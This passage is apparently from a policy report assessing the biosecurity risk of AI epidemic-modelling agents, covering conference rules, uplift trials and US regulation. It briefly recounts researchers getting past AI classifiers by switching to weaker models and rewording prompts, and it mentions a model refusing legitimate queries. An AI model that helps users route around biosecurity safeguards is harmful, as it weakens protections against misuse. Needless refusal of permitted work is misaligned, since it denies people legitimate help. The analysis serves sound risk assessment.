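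When a paper doesn't discuss misuse, the omission is not evidence that the tool is safe or that its developers were negligent, because it could have several explanations. The researchers may have considered misuse and dismissed it, never thought of it, or decided it was unwise to discuss in public. They may also not have been asked, which is quite plausible for Gozzi and colleagues. Their paper ends with the standard declarations of a journal article, on competing interests, data availability and the use of AI in writing, and none of these requires a view on societal impact. The omission does mean that an outsider who wants to assess the tool has no developer's reasoning to start from.

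Of these four papers, one describes the risk as low, one explicitly names dual-use risks, and two do not address the question, so "developers say the risk is low" would be a poor summary.

### Why papers contain these statements

Whether a paper has an impact statement depends largely on where its authors submit it. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) required all authors to include one. The statement had to discuss the work's potential broader impact, including ethical aspects and future consequences for society. It went in a separate section before the references and did not count towards the page limit.

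ICML also supplied two ready-made sentences that authors could use if their work raised only the familiar implications of advancing machine learning. The sentences acknowledge many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The organisers encouraged authors to think first about whether their work needed more than this, and noted that the statement would be visible if somebody later flagged the paper for ethics review.

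EPIAGENT's preprint is dated 27 February 2026, a month after ICML's deadline, and its impact statement has the title and position that ICML prescribes. Datta and colleagues may have included the statement because they submitted the paper to ICML, but they do not name a conference, so this is only a guess. If it is right, they could have used ICML's stock sentences, which give readers nothing to check, but chose to write something more informative.

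ICML's rules put only modest pressure on authors to get their impact statements right. Under its reviewing criteria, reproducible experiments or sound theory should support all of a paper's claims. Taken literally, this means an impact statement would need far more than a sentence about what the tool doesn't do. But the only procedure ICML sets out for ethical problems is that reviewers may flag a paper for an ethics committee to comment on. The committee cannot reject the paper, though the programme chairs can in extreme cases.

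NeurIPS (2026), another of the field's main conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist but not to include a section on broader impacts. Authors should still consider possible harms and may discuss them anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counts toward the page limit, so writing about misuse may leave less room for results.

The NeurIPS code of ethics addresses dual use more directly than ICML's instructions do. It asks researchers to consider foreseeable situations in which people could use their technology to "harm, injure or kill", whether through its direct application, side effects or misuse. It proposes that they release models with a high risk of misuse or dual use only with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. To prevent misuse, it also asks for licences that state the intended use and limitations of any data or model. Under the code, a statement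 of intended use is a condition that a developer places on users. The EPIAGENT statement instead uses it as a reason to expect little risk, which is much harder to justify.

ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, only recommends an ethics statement in its guidelines for 2027. Authors who know of no ethical issue in their work need not include one. An author who thought hard about misuse and found nothing will therefore submit the same blank as an author who never thought about it. (A statement on the use of AI tools, by contrast, is compulsory.)

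Researchers in computational linguistics submit many of their papers through a shared reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review, which expects a completed checklist and a discussion of limitations and societal impacts, good or bad. ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that the completed checklists would appear alongside accepted papers, starting with the EMNLP 2025 conference. This small change is useful because outsiders can now compare an author's answers with the paper.

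These rules explain why a developer might write only two or three sentences about risk. ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR all ask authors to reflect on it, to varying degrees, but none asks for a misuse test, so a developer who has complied may only have thought about the risk.

### What developers of biological AI tools report

Developers of biological AI tools have had more practice at discussing the risk of misuse. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025) introduces a public collection of roughly 10 to 20 examples of what these developers say and do about it. One tab of the spreadsheet classifies the tools and another quotes the developers. The collection is a first draft, and its compilers sought out public statements, so it can't show how common such statements are.

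Its most useful feature is that it separates five steps a developer might conflate: acknowledging dual-use risk, consulting experts, filtering the training data, evaluating the tool for dangerous uses, and publishing the results of those evaluations. A developer can do any of these without the others.

One example is the entry for AlphaFold 3, a system from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Users have to log in to a secure server. Shiying. H and ptnhean credit the developers with acknowledging the risk, engaging experts, evaluating the system for dual-use risk and consulting the community. The compilers quote a passage in which the developers report engaging more than 50 domain experts. The entry doesn't list publishing the evaluation results among the developers' actions, so an outsider relying on it learns that an evaluation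 took place but may not be able to judge how good it was.

By the same standard, Samaei and colleagues have acknowledged dual-use risk and made recommendations about access, but they report no misuse evaluation or consultation with biosecurity experts. Datta and colleagues would get no credit in any category, because the repository doesn't record statements about what a tool does not do.

Comparing EPIAGENT with AlphaFold 3 is somewhat unfair, because AlphaFold 3 works directly with biological molecules and developers should spend more effort on tools that are closer to the hazard. EPIAGENT's developers don't need 50 experts to confirm that a system for fitting curves to weekly deaths does not design proteins, though they might need a few to judge whether that is enough to make the risk low.

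### Intention, function and tested behaviour

Identifying what kind of claim each sentence makes clears up much of the confusion about these statements. A claim about intention is about what the developers want people to do with the tool. A claim about function is about what the tool's parts are built to do. A claim about tested behaviour is about what happened when someone tried to make the tool do something it shouldn't. Evidence for one kind of claim often doesn't support another.

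| Statement | Kind of claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIAGENT is strictly for decision support and modelling | Intention | Licence terms or access rules, and some sign that the developers enforce them | None beyond the sentence itself |
| EPIAGENT does not design pathogens | Function | A full account of inputs, outputs and code | A detailed description of the system |
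| EPIAGENT does not guide laboratory work | Function, and also behaviour if its language models will answer off-topic requests | The same account, plus trial requests | The description, but no trial requests |
| EpidemIQs users may not remove the watermark | Intention | The policy, and a record of enforcement | The policy |
| EpidemIQs runs only if a query is safe and in scope | Tested behaviour | Error rates on harmful and on legitimate queries | None |

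Intention is the easiest to establish and the least informative about risk. Gozzi and colleagues plainly built their framework for public-health research, but they released it under the GPL-3.0, an open-source licence that lets anyone run the software for any purpose, so their intentions do not limit how others use it. Most scientific software is similar, and there is nothing wrong with that.

Claims about what a tool does are more useful, and EPIAGENT's statement is strongest on these. They are less certain when the tool contains a general-purpose language model. "Does not provide laboratory guidance" could mean that no component exists for that purpose, which a reader can confirm from the paper. It could also mean that the system would not give such guidance if a user asked for it. EPIAGENT would probably try to turn an off-topic request into a flow graph and fail, but someone would have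 to test this.

When a claim rests on tested behaviour, the size of the test matters. Suppose a query classifier stops all 20 harmful requests in a test. A classifier that misses 14% of such requests would still stop all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05), so the test cannot rule out a miss rate of up to about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 requests without a miss. Even then, the result holds only for requests like those in the test, and a determined user will look for different ones.

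The testers would also have to count how many legitimate queries the classifier refuses, because a classifier that refuses everything never misses a harmful request. Samaei and colleagues had to reword their legitimate questions after o3 refused them. A filter that blocks a harmless question but allows it in different words is responding at least partly to the wording, which is a reason to test such guardrails before relying on them.

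## Why population-level modelling is separated from biological work

The statement about EPIAGENT assumes that a tool can hardly do serious harm if it neither designs pathogens nor guides laboratory work. EPIAGENT's developers do not defend this assumption. Four different arguments could support it, some much stronger than others: an epidemic model contains almost no information about any organism, starting an outbreak takes physical work, modelling software is already free, and public health depends on it.

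### What case counts reveal about a pathogen

An epidemic model takes an assumed transmissibility as input and returns case counts. What the organism does inside the body enters the calculation only as a few rates.

Suppose someone had only the resulting curve and tried to work backwards. Even getting from the curve to the rates is harder than it looks. Early in an outbreak, when nearly everyone is susceptible, the exposed and infectious groups in an SEIR model grow together at some daily rate r, and the equations reduce to:

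(r + σ) × (r + γ) = β × σ

For the 5-day disease in the earlier worked example, with its R0 of 2.5 (β = 0.5, γ = 0.2, σ = 1/3), the formula gives r ≈ 0.147, or a doubling about every 4.7 days. A disease with a 10-day infectious period (γ = 0.1) would have the same r if its transmission rate were about 0.356, which means an R0 of nearly 3.6. The two diseases grow equally fast at the start, although one has a much higher R0, so an analyst would need other data to tell them apart.

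The rates in an epidemic model can't be used to reconstruct an organism. Very different diseases can have the same R0, which doesn't measure severity. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) notes that Ebola can kill up to 90% of patients but spreads only through close contact, while measles is the most contagious virus but has a fairly low death rate. A modeller who wants to project deaths has to enter the death rate separately. Even a full set of these numbers describes a pathogen only in the way that top speed and fuel consumption describe an engine, without enough information to build it.

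The best argument for separating population-level modelling from biological work is that an epidemic model needs transmissibility as an input. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (US National Academies, 2025) recommends monitoring for AI models that accurately predict transmissibility and the ability to cause disease, and such a model would produce that input. The argument therefore covers a tool like EPIAGENT, whose users supply the disease assumptions or fit them to case data, but it would not cover a tool that worked out transmissibility from a genetic sequence.

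The argument also establishes only that the output is no help in making a pathogen. Information that isn't about an organism can still be useful to someone with bad intentions. EpidemIQs, for example, raises concerns about misleading forecasts.

### Harm takes physical work

Causing an outbreak on purpose requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and an epidemic model supplies none of them. The National Academies make the stronger claim that producing a biological weapon takes resource-intensive experiments, a bottleneck that even biological AI tools do not relieve. If this is true of a system that designs proteins, it is surely also true of one that projects hospital occupancy.

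Separating population-level modelling from biological work involves two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the tool does not help with laboratory work. This is true of EPIAGENT, and discoveries about other AI systems would not change that. The second is that laboratory work is so difficult that help with anything else hardly matters. This claim depends on how difficult the work is, which may change.

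The risk that a modelling tool adds can depend on how likely the laboratory work is to succeed, as a toy calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that harm occurs only if the laboratory work succeeds, with probability p, and a second, independent condition is met, with probability q. A tool that raises q from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.1 × p to the overall probability of harm. That is one in ten thousand if p is one in a thousand, but one in a hundred if p is one in ten. Evidence about how much AI helps people with laboratory work therefore matters for judging modelling tools, even though these tools play no part in that work.

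### The Active Site trial

The largest public experiment on this question is the randomised trial by Hong and colleagues at Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial, published in February 2026, ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

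Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and had them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

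The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them, compared with five of the 76 without AI. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four (P = 0.759).

People with AI tended to get further before they got stuck. They had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059), and the group with AI succeeded about six days sooner. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

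"No significant uplift" is an accurate summary, but it is weaker evidence than readers may assume. Hong and colleagues planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For the main outcome, AI's plausible effect ranges from cutting the success rate to a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6.

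Like the researchers, forecasters overestimated novices. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Their forecasts for novices were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

Other limits of the trial could bias its results in either direction. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one continuous process, so finishing the tasks would not have shown that they could do the whole job on their own. But they had only four hours of training in using AI and could not study at home. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, written by someone who worked on the trial, acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such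 trials overstate or understate real-world effects.

In November 2026, a follow-up paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), re-examined participants' chats and notebooks from the DNA task. The task begins with choosing the right pieces and the right way to join them, which people can do at a computer. The paper found that only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. Because only 12 of the 56 went on to succeed, the original count had made poor lab technique seem to be the main problem.

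So the laboratory success rate might have been 12 out of 29 (41%) rather than 12 out of 56 (21%). The 41% figure is probably too high, because people who solved the puzzle may also have been better in the laboratory. But much of the failure came from bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Repeating the trial with current models could well show more uplift.

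### Evidence from later in 2026

Newer systems are very good at the parts of laboratory work done on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading models match or exceed human experts on a set of tasks that require both biology and programming. One model also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA.

Robots matter to this argument because they could replace some of the manual skill that novices lack. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026), Turner, a data scientist with a background in biodefence, discusses AutoDNA, a Chinese laboratory where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. The person making the request needs less skill, but the laboratory still depended on skilled people to build it, prepare its supplies and step in when equipment failed. Turner notes that the AutoDNA study does not establish that a novice could use such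 a laboratory for dangerous work.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 gave mixed results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's safety report on an evaluation in which the model had to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work with harmless organisms and no human steering. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift on this test. In a separate exercise, two experts in pandemic science found the model weak at devising new biological threats.

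*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports more reassuring results from a randomised trial covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The trial involved 527 red teams, which acted as attackers, and 67 experts. Overall uplift fell below the study's threshold, and biology was the area of least concern.

AI companies are more cautious about their own products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the whole GPT-5.6 family as having "High" capability in biological and chemical risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, which covers an earlier product, defines that level as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI applied the label to the earlier product as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it met the threshold. The label means that OpenAI could not rule out the ability,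 which is a weaker claim than finding that the ability exists.

Some biologists think the field should never have relied on inexperience as a barrier. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The Active Site trial gives this argument some support, since far more novices than expected learned to grow cells, a task that supposedly depends on knowledge people pick up from a mentor. But about 94% of participants failed to finish the core tasks in eight weeks, even though their laboratory had everything they needed.

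On balance, laboratory work is still a bottleneck, but it may be less of one than it was in 2025. This does not affect the claim that EPIAGENT does not help with laboratory work, but it makes the claim that other kinds of help hardly matter less secure. That second claim will weaken further as laboratory work gets easier.

### Wider access and greater severity

Developers mention laboratory guidance and pathogen design separately because the two raise different concerns. Laboratory guidance mainly lets more people do what only trained people could do before, while pathogen design mainly makes the worst possible outcome worse than anything that exists now could cause.

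The distinction between language models and biological design tools goes back to *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023). Most people could cause almost no biological harm, while a few state programmes could cause a great deal. On Sandbrink's account, language models increase the harm that people at all levels of capability could cause without raising the maximum much, whereas design tools raise the maximum. Together, they could raise the maximum and put that new maximum within reach of many more people.

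The two worries also call for different remedies. Sandbrink suggests controlling access to language models and testing them before release, since a few companies make the most capable ones. Many academic groups make design tools and publish them openly, so for these he puts more weight on screening orders for synthetic DNA, the point where a design becomes physical.

The division has become less clear since 2023. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, notes that for one kind of protein design, about one design in a thousand worked in 2022, compared with about half in 2025. Because far fewer designs need testing, a small team can now do the work, which widens access. General-purpose models have meanwhile gained specialist skills, and *ABC-Bench* found them performing at expert level on some design tasks.

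The National Academies wrote in 2025 that existing tools could not design a virus from scratch. Scientists have since grown AI-designed viruses in the lab. But Kaelber says that AI still cannot invent a completely new one, and that making any virus requires access to the biology supply chain.

An epidemic model has no obvious place in this scheme. It does not make any pathogen worse or help anyone obtain one, which is a good reason for EPIAGENT's two exclusions. But Sandbrink's account of how language models widen access covers more than laboratory help. It also includes explaining dual-use topics, suggesting avenues for misuse, and making misuse look easier than it is, which could encourage more people to try. A tool that gives no laboratory guidance may still do some of these things, particularly if it contains a general-purpose language model. Sandbrink's scheme is also not a complete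 list of risks, since he sets disinformation aside as a problem less specific to biology.

### Who has asked AI for dangerous biological help

Until recently, the evidence about misuse came almost entirely from tests. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases, three involving viruses and two involving toxins, in which people had used its Claude models for research that could support biological weapons development. The users were working scientists who had got around the company's regional restrictions. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and much of the work could equally have served medicine.

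The amount of help the models gave varied a lot. In one case, Anthropic's classifiers blocked the sensitive requests on its better models, so the researcher used its weakest ones, which Anthropic thinks gave mainly clerical help. In another, a recent model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The classifiers let most of the toxin work through, as Anthropic had intended, because it had built them to keep novices away from information about known weapons, and these users were experts exploring new compounds.

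Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It writes that for current models "the evidence is no longer certain", and it has tightened its restrictions.

Outside reviewers have used stronger language. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who called the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. He may be right, but the published evidence doesn't establish it. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Volz that the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

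Which cases turned up also depends on where Anthropic looked. The company searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because the company selected the cases for being notable, nobody can use them to calculate how common such requests are.

None of the five cases, as Anthropic describes them, involves an epidemic model. This offers developers of modelling agents little reassurance. Classifiers designed to detect dangerous biology would not necessarily flag a request to simulate an outbreak, so a company could miss such misuse.

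### The software is already free

The argument from availability is that one more modelling tool should add little risk if the capability it offers is already public. Anyone can download established modelling software, and the Epydemix library that Gozzi and colleagues' framework uses was open-source before they added an AI agent to it.

The usual reply is that the software was free, but using it required expertise. Datta and colleagues write that epidemic modelling today relies "heavily on manual model design and expert intervention", and they present EPIAGENT as a way to reduce that reliance. A developer cannot consistently tell health agencies that a tool lets people do modelling they could not do before and tell safety reviewers that it gives nobody a new ability.

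Research on novices gives the reply some support. AI has so far helped people much more with computer work than with laboratory work, and building an epidemic model is computer work. But the fourfold gain in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found was for biology tasks. The 47 participants who did the coding and agentic tasks had scientific or technical backgrounds and already knew some Python. The 10 without such backgrounds did only written and multiple-choice tasks. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who cannot program at all, the group that matters here.

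A developer could answer that the right comparison is with other AI tools. Someone without the Epydemix framework can still have a general coding agent use the free library, and in Gozzi and colleagues' own tests, agents that did so reached the same broad conclusions about vaccination at a higher cost. Compared with those agents, the framework adds convenience more than ability. The argument is weaker for EpidemIQs, because it succeeded far more often than a single agent with the same tools.

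This answer is fair to any one developer, but if every developer compares a new tool with the latest rival, each can truthfully report a small increase in risk while the total keeps growing, and nobody compares that total with the risk in a world without such tools. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this kind of comparison for a much more dangerous subject. To estimate the marginal risk of releasing its Beam model, the company tested whether novices got more help planning biological weapons work from Beam than from Kimi K3, another company's model. The comparison is a sensible way to measure what one release adds, though the study was small, its results were not statistically significant, and it involved no laboratory work.

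Availability is therefore weak evidence that modelling agents as a class are low-risk. It can't show that they are high-risk either, because a large gain in the ability to model epidemics is dangerous only if that ability is useful for causing harm.

### Public health needs the models

Nobody seriously disputes the benefit of these tools. Epidemic models guided major decisions during COVID-19, and Datta and colleagues note that the modelling efforts begun then have since expanded to influenza and RSV, another common respiratory virus. When a new variant appears or a policy changes, experts have to redesign their models by hand, which takes time a health agency may not have. The National Academies also credit AI with helping to track outbreaks, give early warning and decide where to send resources.

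This argument, however, does not support a low-risk claim, because a benefit can justify accepting a risk but does not make the risk smaller. The argument also doesn't separate modelling from biological work, since AI tools that design proteins can speed up the development of vaccines and treatments too. If being useful to medicine were enough to make a tool low-risk, most biological AI tools would qualify.

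A narrower version does bear on risk. Kaelber argues that the main defence against AI-assisted biological threats is the ability to counter pandemics of viruses that are already known. Health agencies would use epidemic models to respond to any large outbreak, whether natural, accidental or deliberate, so better models could reduce the damage from the events that biosecurity experts worry about. To count this in a tool's favour, a developer would need some evidence that agencies would use the tool and that its projections are good enough to improve their decisions.

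The benefit also gives developers a reason to be careful about restrictions. When AlphaFold 3's developers limited its use on certain viral sequences, they initially shut out researchers trying to design an mpox vaccine. According to the National Academies, the researchers waited several weeks for access. If cases doubled every 4.7 days, as in the earlier example, a three-week delay at the start of an outbreak would mean about 22 times as many cases.

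## How published rules and risk lists classify these tools

A developer can also cite published rules to support a low-risk claim. US agencies, research institutes and industry groups have tried to sort biological research or AI tools by risk, and hardly any of their documents restrict epidemic models. How much this supports the claim depends on why most of the documents don't restrict these models.

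If a framework explicitly excludes epidemic modelling, its writers at least considered the subject, though they may have left it out for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the limits of an agency's powers. If a framework doesn't mention epidemic modelling, its writers may have thought it harmless, been working on another problem, or never thought of it. A reviewer usually can't tell which, so the omission doesn't show that anyone judged these tools safe.

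The test case here is a plain modelling agent like EPIAGENT, which takes disease assumptions and case counts, returns projections, and uses no genetic data.

### US oversight before 2026

The US government controls risky biological research mainly by attaching conditions to its funding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties covered the safety and security of such research at the time. The partial exception was the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates who may possess, use or transfer certain organisms and toxins. The programme does not apply to an AI modelling agent because the agent contains no organisms or toxins.

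In May 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a policy with two categories. Category 1, dual-use research of concern, covered experiments that might, for example, make a pathogen more transmissible. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Texas Tech University's *Appendix B*, which reproduces the official guidance, defines these as pathogens resulting from experiments that increase a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence, or weaken existing immunity to it, enough that it may seriously threaten public health.

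The definition borrowed a criterion from epidemiology, that a potential pandemic pathogen be likely capable of "wide and uncontrollable spread in a human population", but it applied to experiments on organisms. Running a simulation did not meet it. Ordinary disease surveillance did not meet it either, because collecting and sequencing patient samples does not enhance a pathogen. When the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asks what would happen if a virus evaded more of the population's immunity, modellers change a number in a file, whereas a laboratory that altered the virus to find out could well have been doing Category 2 research.

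The comparison with surveillance does little to support a developer's claim of low risk, though. Surveillance fell outside the definition because nobody was modifying a pathogen, and the same reasoning would exclude software that designs a pathogen, as long as nobody made the pathogen.

The 2024 U.S. Government policy dealt with software mainly through voluntary guidance, in a section on research that fell outside the policy's scope but might still pose biosafety or biosecurity risks. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) describes the guidance on computing as a recommendation to oversee models that people could use to design new biological agents or more dangerous versions of pandemic pathogens. An agent that only builds epidemic models designs neither, so it falls outside that description.

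UMBC's *Dual Use Research of Concern and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*, a guide for researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, gives a broader version of the advice. It encourages organisations to assess in silico studies (those done entirely on a computer) and the use of AI and other technologies that "model or manipulate biological systems". That arguably covers agents that model epidemics, since an epidemic can be considered a biological system. Whether the advice seemed to include epidemic models therefore depended on which summary a researcher read.

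The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research (work that may make a biological agent more dangerous). The order also required the government to revise or replace the 2024 policy by 2 September 2025, according to the University of California's *Dual Use Research of Concern and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* (2025), but the replacement arrived more than ten months late. In the meantime, the university kept its own version in force wherever the funding agency had not withdrawn the federal policy.

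### The policy in force in December 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which OSTP approved on 20 July 2026, replaces the 2024 policy and three earlier ones. It bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research. To meet the definition, research must involve a biological agent and seek, achieve or substantially risk one of seven outcomes, such as increasing the agent's transmissibility or changing which species it infects. It must also be capable of causing significant negative societal consequences. Agencies may fund research that could lead to one of these outcomes, but only after an independent government-wide body reviews it.

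An AI tool that only builds epidemic models does not meet the first part of the definition because it does not involve a biological agent. The policy defines a biological agent as a microorganism, infectious material, a component of either, or a toxin. Doubling the transmission rate in a simulation does not make any real biological agent more transmissible.

The policy applies only if both parts are true, and projecting a surge in hospital admissions isn't research with a biological agent, however someone might use the projection. The second part might still concern a modeller, because one of the policy's examples of a significant negative consequence is a surge in admissions that impairs the health system, which is what the Italian vaccination exercise was estimating. The policy also counts information hazards, meaning harms that come from spreading knowledge.

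The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, which may include the "development of computational models and software", unless it involves an entity of concern. This wording is broad enough to cover epidemic models, though it doesn't mention them.

This clause doesn't show that a tool is low-risk, though a developer might quote it as official support for that claim. The same sentence also leaves people free to design novel biological agents on a computer. The prohibition and the review requirement apply once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the agent. The clause therefore treats epidemic models and pathogen-design programs alike, and nobody would conclude from it that pathogen-design programs are low-risk.

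The exception for entities of concern could apply to a modelling agent because of who develops it or where, rather than what it does. The exception covers research in a country of concern, and research outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. The policy defines life sciences research as research on "the study or use of living organisms, viruses, or their products", which doesn't mention epidemiology but could cover a study of how a virus spreads. On that reading, a federally funded team could not develop its agent jointly with a listed foreign institute, although it could develop an identical one at home. The lead researcher would also have to state in writing that the project was not dangerous gain-of-function research, which would be true but would not address misuse of the software.

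OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, including computational research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) calls this group a new oversight body that will review how people use and develop the technology, but the policy gives it only the job of monitoring. The group's work may lead to rules for modelling tools, but the policy currently has none.

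The US National Institutes of Health notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives agencies 90 days to set up the independent review body and 120 days to publish guidance. Counting from 20 July 2026, those periods ended on 18 October and 17 November. The 120-day limit appears in a later section of the policy, while the introduction allows 180 days for the guidance. Research institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The suspension of potentially dangerous research continues until both the guidance and the independent review body are in place. A reviewer should read the funding agency's own guidance alongside the policy, in case it adds something about computational work. Research that the policy permits may also need to satisfy export controls and the select agent rules, which still apply separately.

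NIH (2026) has also drafted a new biosafety policy and accepted comments on it until 19 October. The draft would apply to biomedical research "in laboratory settings" that involves known or potential biohazards, so it would not cover a modelling agent, which meets neither condition.

### Experts who think the rules neglect computing

The absence of epidemic models from these policies is less reassuring because some experts doubt that the policies handle computational research well. Such concerns led the National Academies to hold a workshop in April 2025. According to the Academies, policies on dual-use research typically focus on physical laboratory work and do not effectively guide the assessment of what computational studies produce. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government, had also taken up the subject through a working group. NSABB's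 *Working Group on in silico Research and Computational Models Roster* (2025) lists a professor of epidemiology among the group's members.

At the workshop, Del Valle (2025), a chief scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, used an epidemic model as the case study in *Navigating the Dissemination of Computational Models*. The model, EpiCast, is an agent-based simulation of respiratory disease across the United States, with 324 million simulated people who each have 25 attributes, such as age and household structure. She argues in her slides that biosecurity guidelines focus too narrowly on experimental data and lack standard definitions for judging the risks of in silico research. She also compares in silico modelling with nuclear technology, which has treaties and inspections. The only enforcement she lists for in silico modelling is by journals and funders.

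Del Valle suggests three questions for computational research in general: whether it enables capabilities that someone could repurpose for harm, whether a non-expert could easily exploit it, and whether it could inform or inspire malicious actors. The second question is awkward for modelling agents because their developers are trying to let non-experts do the work. A developer could fairly reply that ease of use matters only if there is something harmful to exploit, but would then have to argue that the tool offers nothing harmful.

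These are one scientist's slides, not a rule, and they don't estimate how likely misuse is. But they show that at least one experienced modeller thinks epidemic models belong in the discussion, which makes it hard to argue that the rules omit the subject because everyone agrees it is harmless.

### Pannu and colleagues: capabilities instead of lists of organisms

Many biosecurity rules start from a list of dangerous organisms. Lists are easy to follow because they draw clear lines, but they adapt poorly to new technology and can create a false sense of security. Pannu and colleagues argue that evaluations of AI models should instead start from what a model enables its users to do. According to CITI Program's summary for research institutions, the new US policy makes a similar change, from pathogen lists to a review of consequences.

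A list of organisms would work poorly for epidemic models. The Italian exercise concerned an unnamed new respiratory virus with an R0 of 2.5, so a reviewer would have had no name to look up. If the user had entered the name of a listed pathogen and kept the same numbers, the name would have matched the list, but the projections would have been the same.

Pannu and colleagues built their alternative by matching each experimental outcome singled out in the 2024 policy with emerging AI capabilities. Most of these capabilities involve designing or altering biological material, but one is modelling how a disease is likely to spread through a population, with and without control measures, "based on pathogen genomic data". Of the frameworks discussed here, theirs comes closest to naming epidemic modelling.

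A plain modelling agent meets most of this description, since it projects spread and is mainly used to compare projections with and without an intervention. But it falls outside the entry because it does not work from genomic data. This is better for a developer than if the list had not mentioned epidemiological modelling, because Pannu and colleagues evidently had such modelling in mind and attached a condition that the plain tool does not meet. Still, they don't exempt modelling without genomic data or say that it is safe, and they describe their list as illustrative and not exhaustive.

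The entry would also need more work before anyone could test a tool against it. Pannu and colleagues call the capabilities they list generic and want governments and developers to turn them into standard evaluations, with thresholds fixed in advance. For this entry, someone would have to decide how accurately a model must predict spread from a genome before it causes concern. Other entries may be developed first, because this one is in Category 1 and Pannu and colleagues would start with Category 2.

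They also discuss a 2023 executive order that required developers to report large models trained mainly on biological sequence data if the training used more than 10^23 computing operations. The government revoked the order in January 2025, and a modelling agent would not have met the condition about sequence data. They note that the European Union's AI Act exempts models used exclusively for scientific research, but a tool that health agencies use to make decisions may not qualify because the exemption depends on what a model is for.

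### The RAND Europe index

In September 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published an index that rates individual AI tools for biology. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) explains how the researchers chose the tools. They found 1,131: 890 through a literature search, 196 through expert suggestions and 45 through targeted searches. Of these, 367 seemed to have frontier capabilities. The researchers then picked 57 for a full assessment, aiming for a variety of tasks, designs and capabilities relevant to misuse.

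Each tool's score combined judgements of how far its capabilities could contribute to misuse and how mature and available it was. Thirteen tools were in the highest group, "Red", and 15 were in "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the Red tools were open-source.

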